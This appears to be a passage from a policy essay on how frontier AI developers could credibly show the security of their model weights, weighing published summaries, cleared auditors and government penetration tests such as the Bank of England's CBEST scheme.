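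Cryptographers have long followed a rule from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century linguist, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By this rule, a lab should be able to reveal that two people must approve access to the weights, because a thief who knows this still has to get past both. The rule doesn't help with faults such as the outdated machines and forgotten accounts that every large company has, and publishing where those are would be reckless. It is therefore hard to show outsiders how serious the faults are without revealing their location.

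The easiest option is for the company to publish a summary. SB 53 lets a company black out parts of its framework to protect its cybersecurity, but requires it to describe what it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. This deters the worst abuses, since a regulator might later read the original. However, a company that writes its own summary will tend to choose flattering facts. A rule could require every developer to publish the same basic facts about its last red-team exercise, leaving out the route the testers took.

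Auditors with government security clearances could check whether such a summary was true. They could read the list of exceptions, compare it with classified reports on how foreign intelligence services operate, and publish only their conclusion. A Pentagon agency already does something similar for US defence contractors, inspecting and rating how well they protect classified material. The approach suits the higher RAND levels because commercial auditors rarely know what a leading intelligence agency can do.

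The public would have to trust the auditors' verdict, and its value depends on how often they pass companies that should fail. Suppose 30 per cent of companies are secure at the level in question and the auditors pass 90 per cent of those. If they also pass 30 per cent of the insecure ones, a company that passes has only a 56 per cent chance of being secure. If they pass 5 per cent of the insecure ones, the chance rises to 89 per cent. Auditors could make their verdicts more credible by publishing how many companies they had failed, without naming them, though with so few frontier developers readers might guess which ones they were. Auditors whom the companies choose and pay have a reason to be lenient. An auditor who has studied several labs' defences would also be a more valuable recruit for a foreign intelligence service than most of the labs' own engineers.

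Government testing gives the most direct evidence because testers try to beat the defences instead of only judging them. Financial regulators already run similar tests. Since 2014 the Bank of England has run a scheme called CBEST, in which specialist testers imitate real attackers against the live systems of important banks. It publishes the common weaknesses without naming the banks. Since January 2025 an EU law has required important financial firms to undergo such tests, generally every three years. AI developers would need them more often because attackers' tools improve quickly. The tests could also imitate attackers closer to OC4 if intelligence agencies took part, as Nevo proposes.

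But governments have their own interests. An agency that finds a zero-day in a lab's software may prefer to keep it for spying on others. A government that relies on a developer, or is in a dispute with it, may want a particular result. Foreign customers might doubt any verdict from Washington. RAND also treats a developer's own government as a possible attacker. Warner's remark about Mythos illustrates another risk, that officials will reveal a dramatic result without saying what the testers did.

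The three approaches work better together than separately. Government testers can find out whether a state-level attack would succeed, cleared auditors can examine the sites and staff that a test did not reach, and the public can learn what both of them did from a summary with fixed contents. This would take some of a developer's time and expose its secrets to a few dozen more people. That seems reasonable for a company whose models governments consider a matter of national security, but perhaps not for a small developer well behind the frontier.

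Publishing a poor result would probably do little to encourage attacks by a leading state, which already has every reason to try and would learn little from hearing that a company is below SL4. A criminal gang might pay more attention to news that a company had failed at SL3. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a similar delay would work for a single open route of attack. Missing air gaps or unsuitable chips take years to fix, however, so a regulator would have to decide whether customers and other governments should know the company's security level in the meantime.
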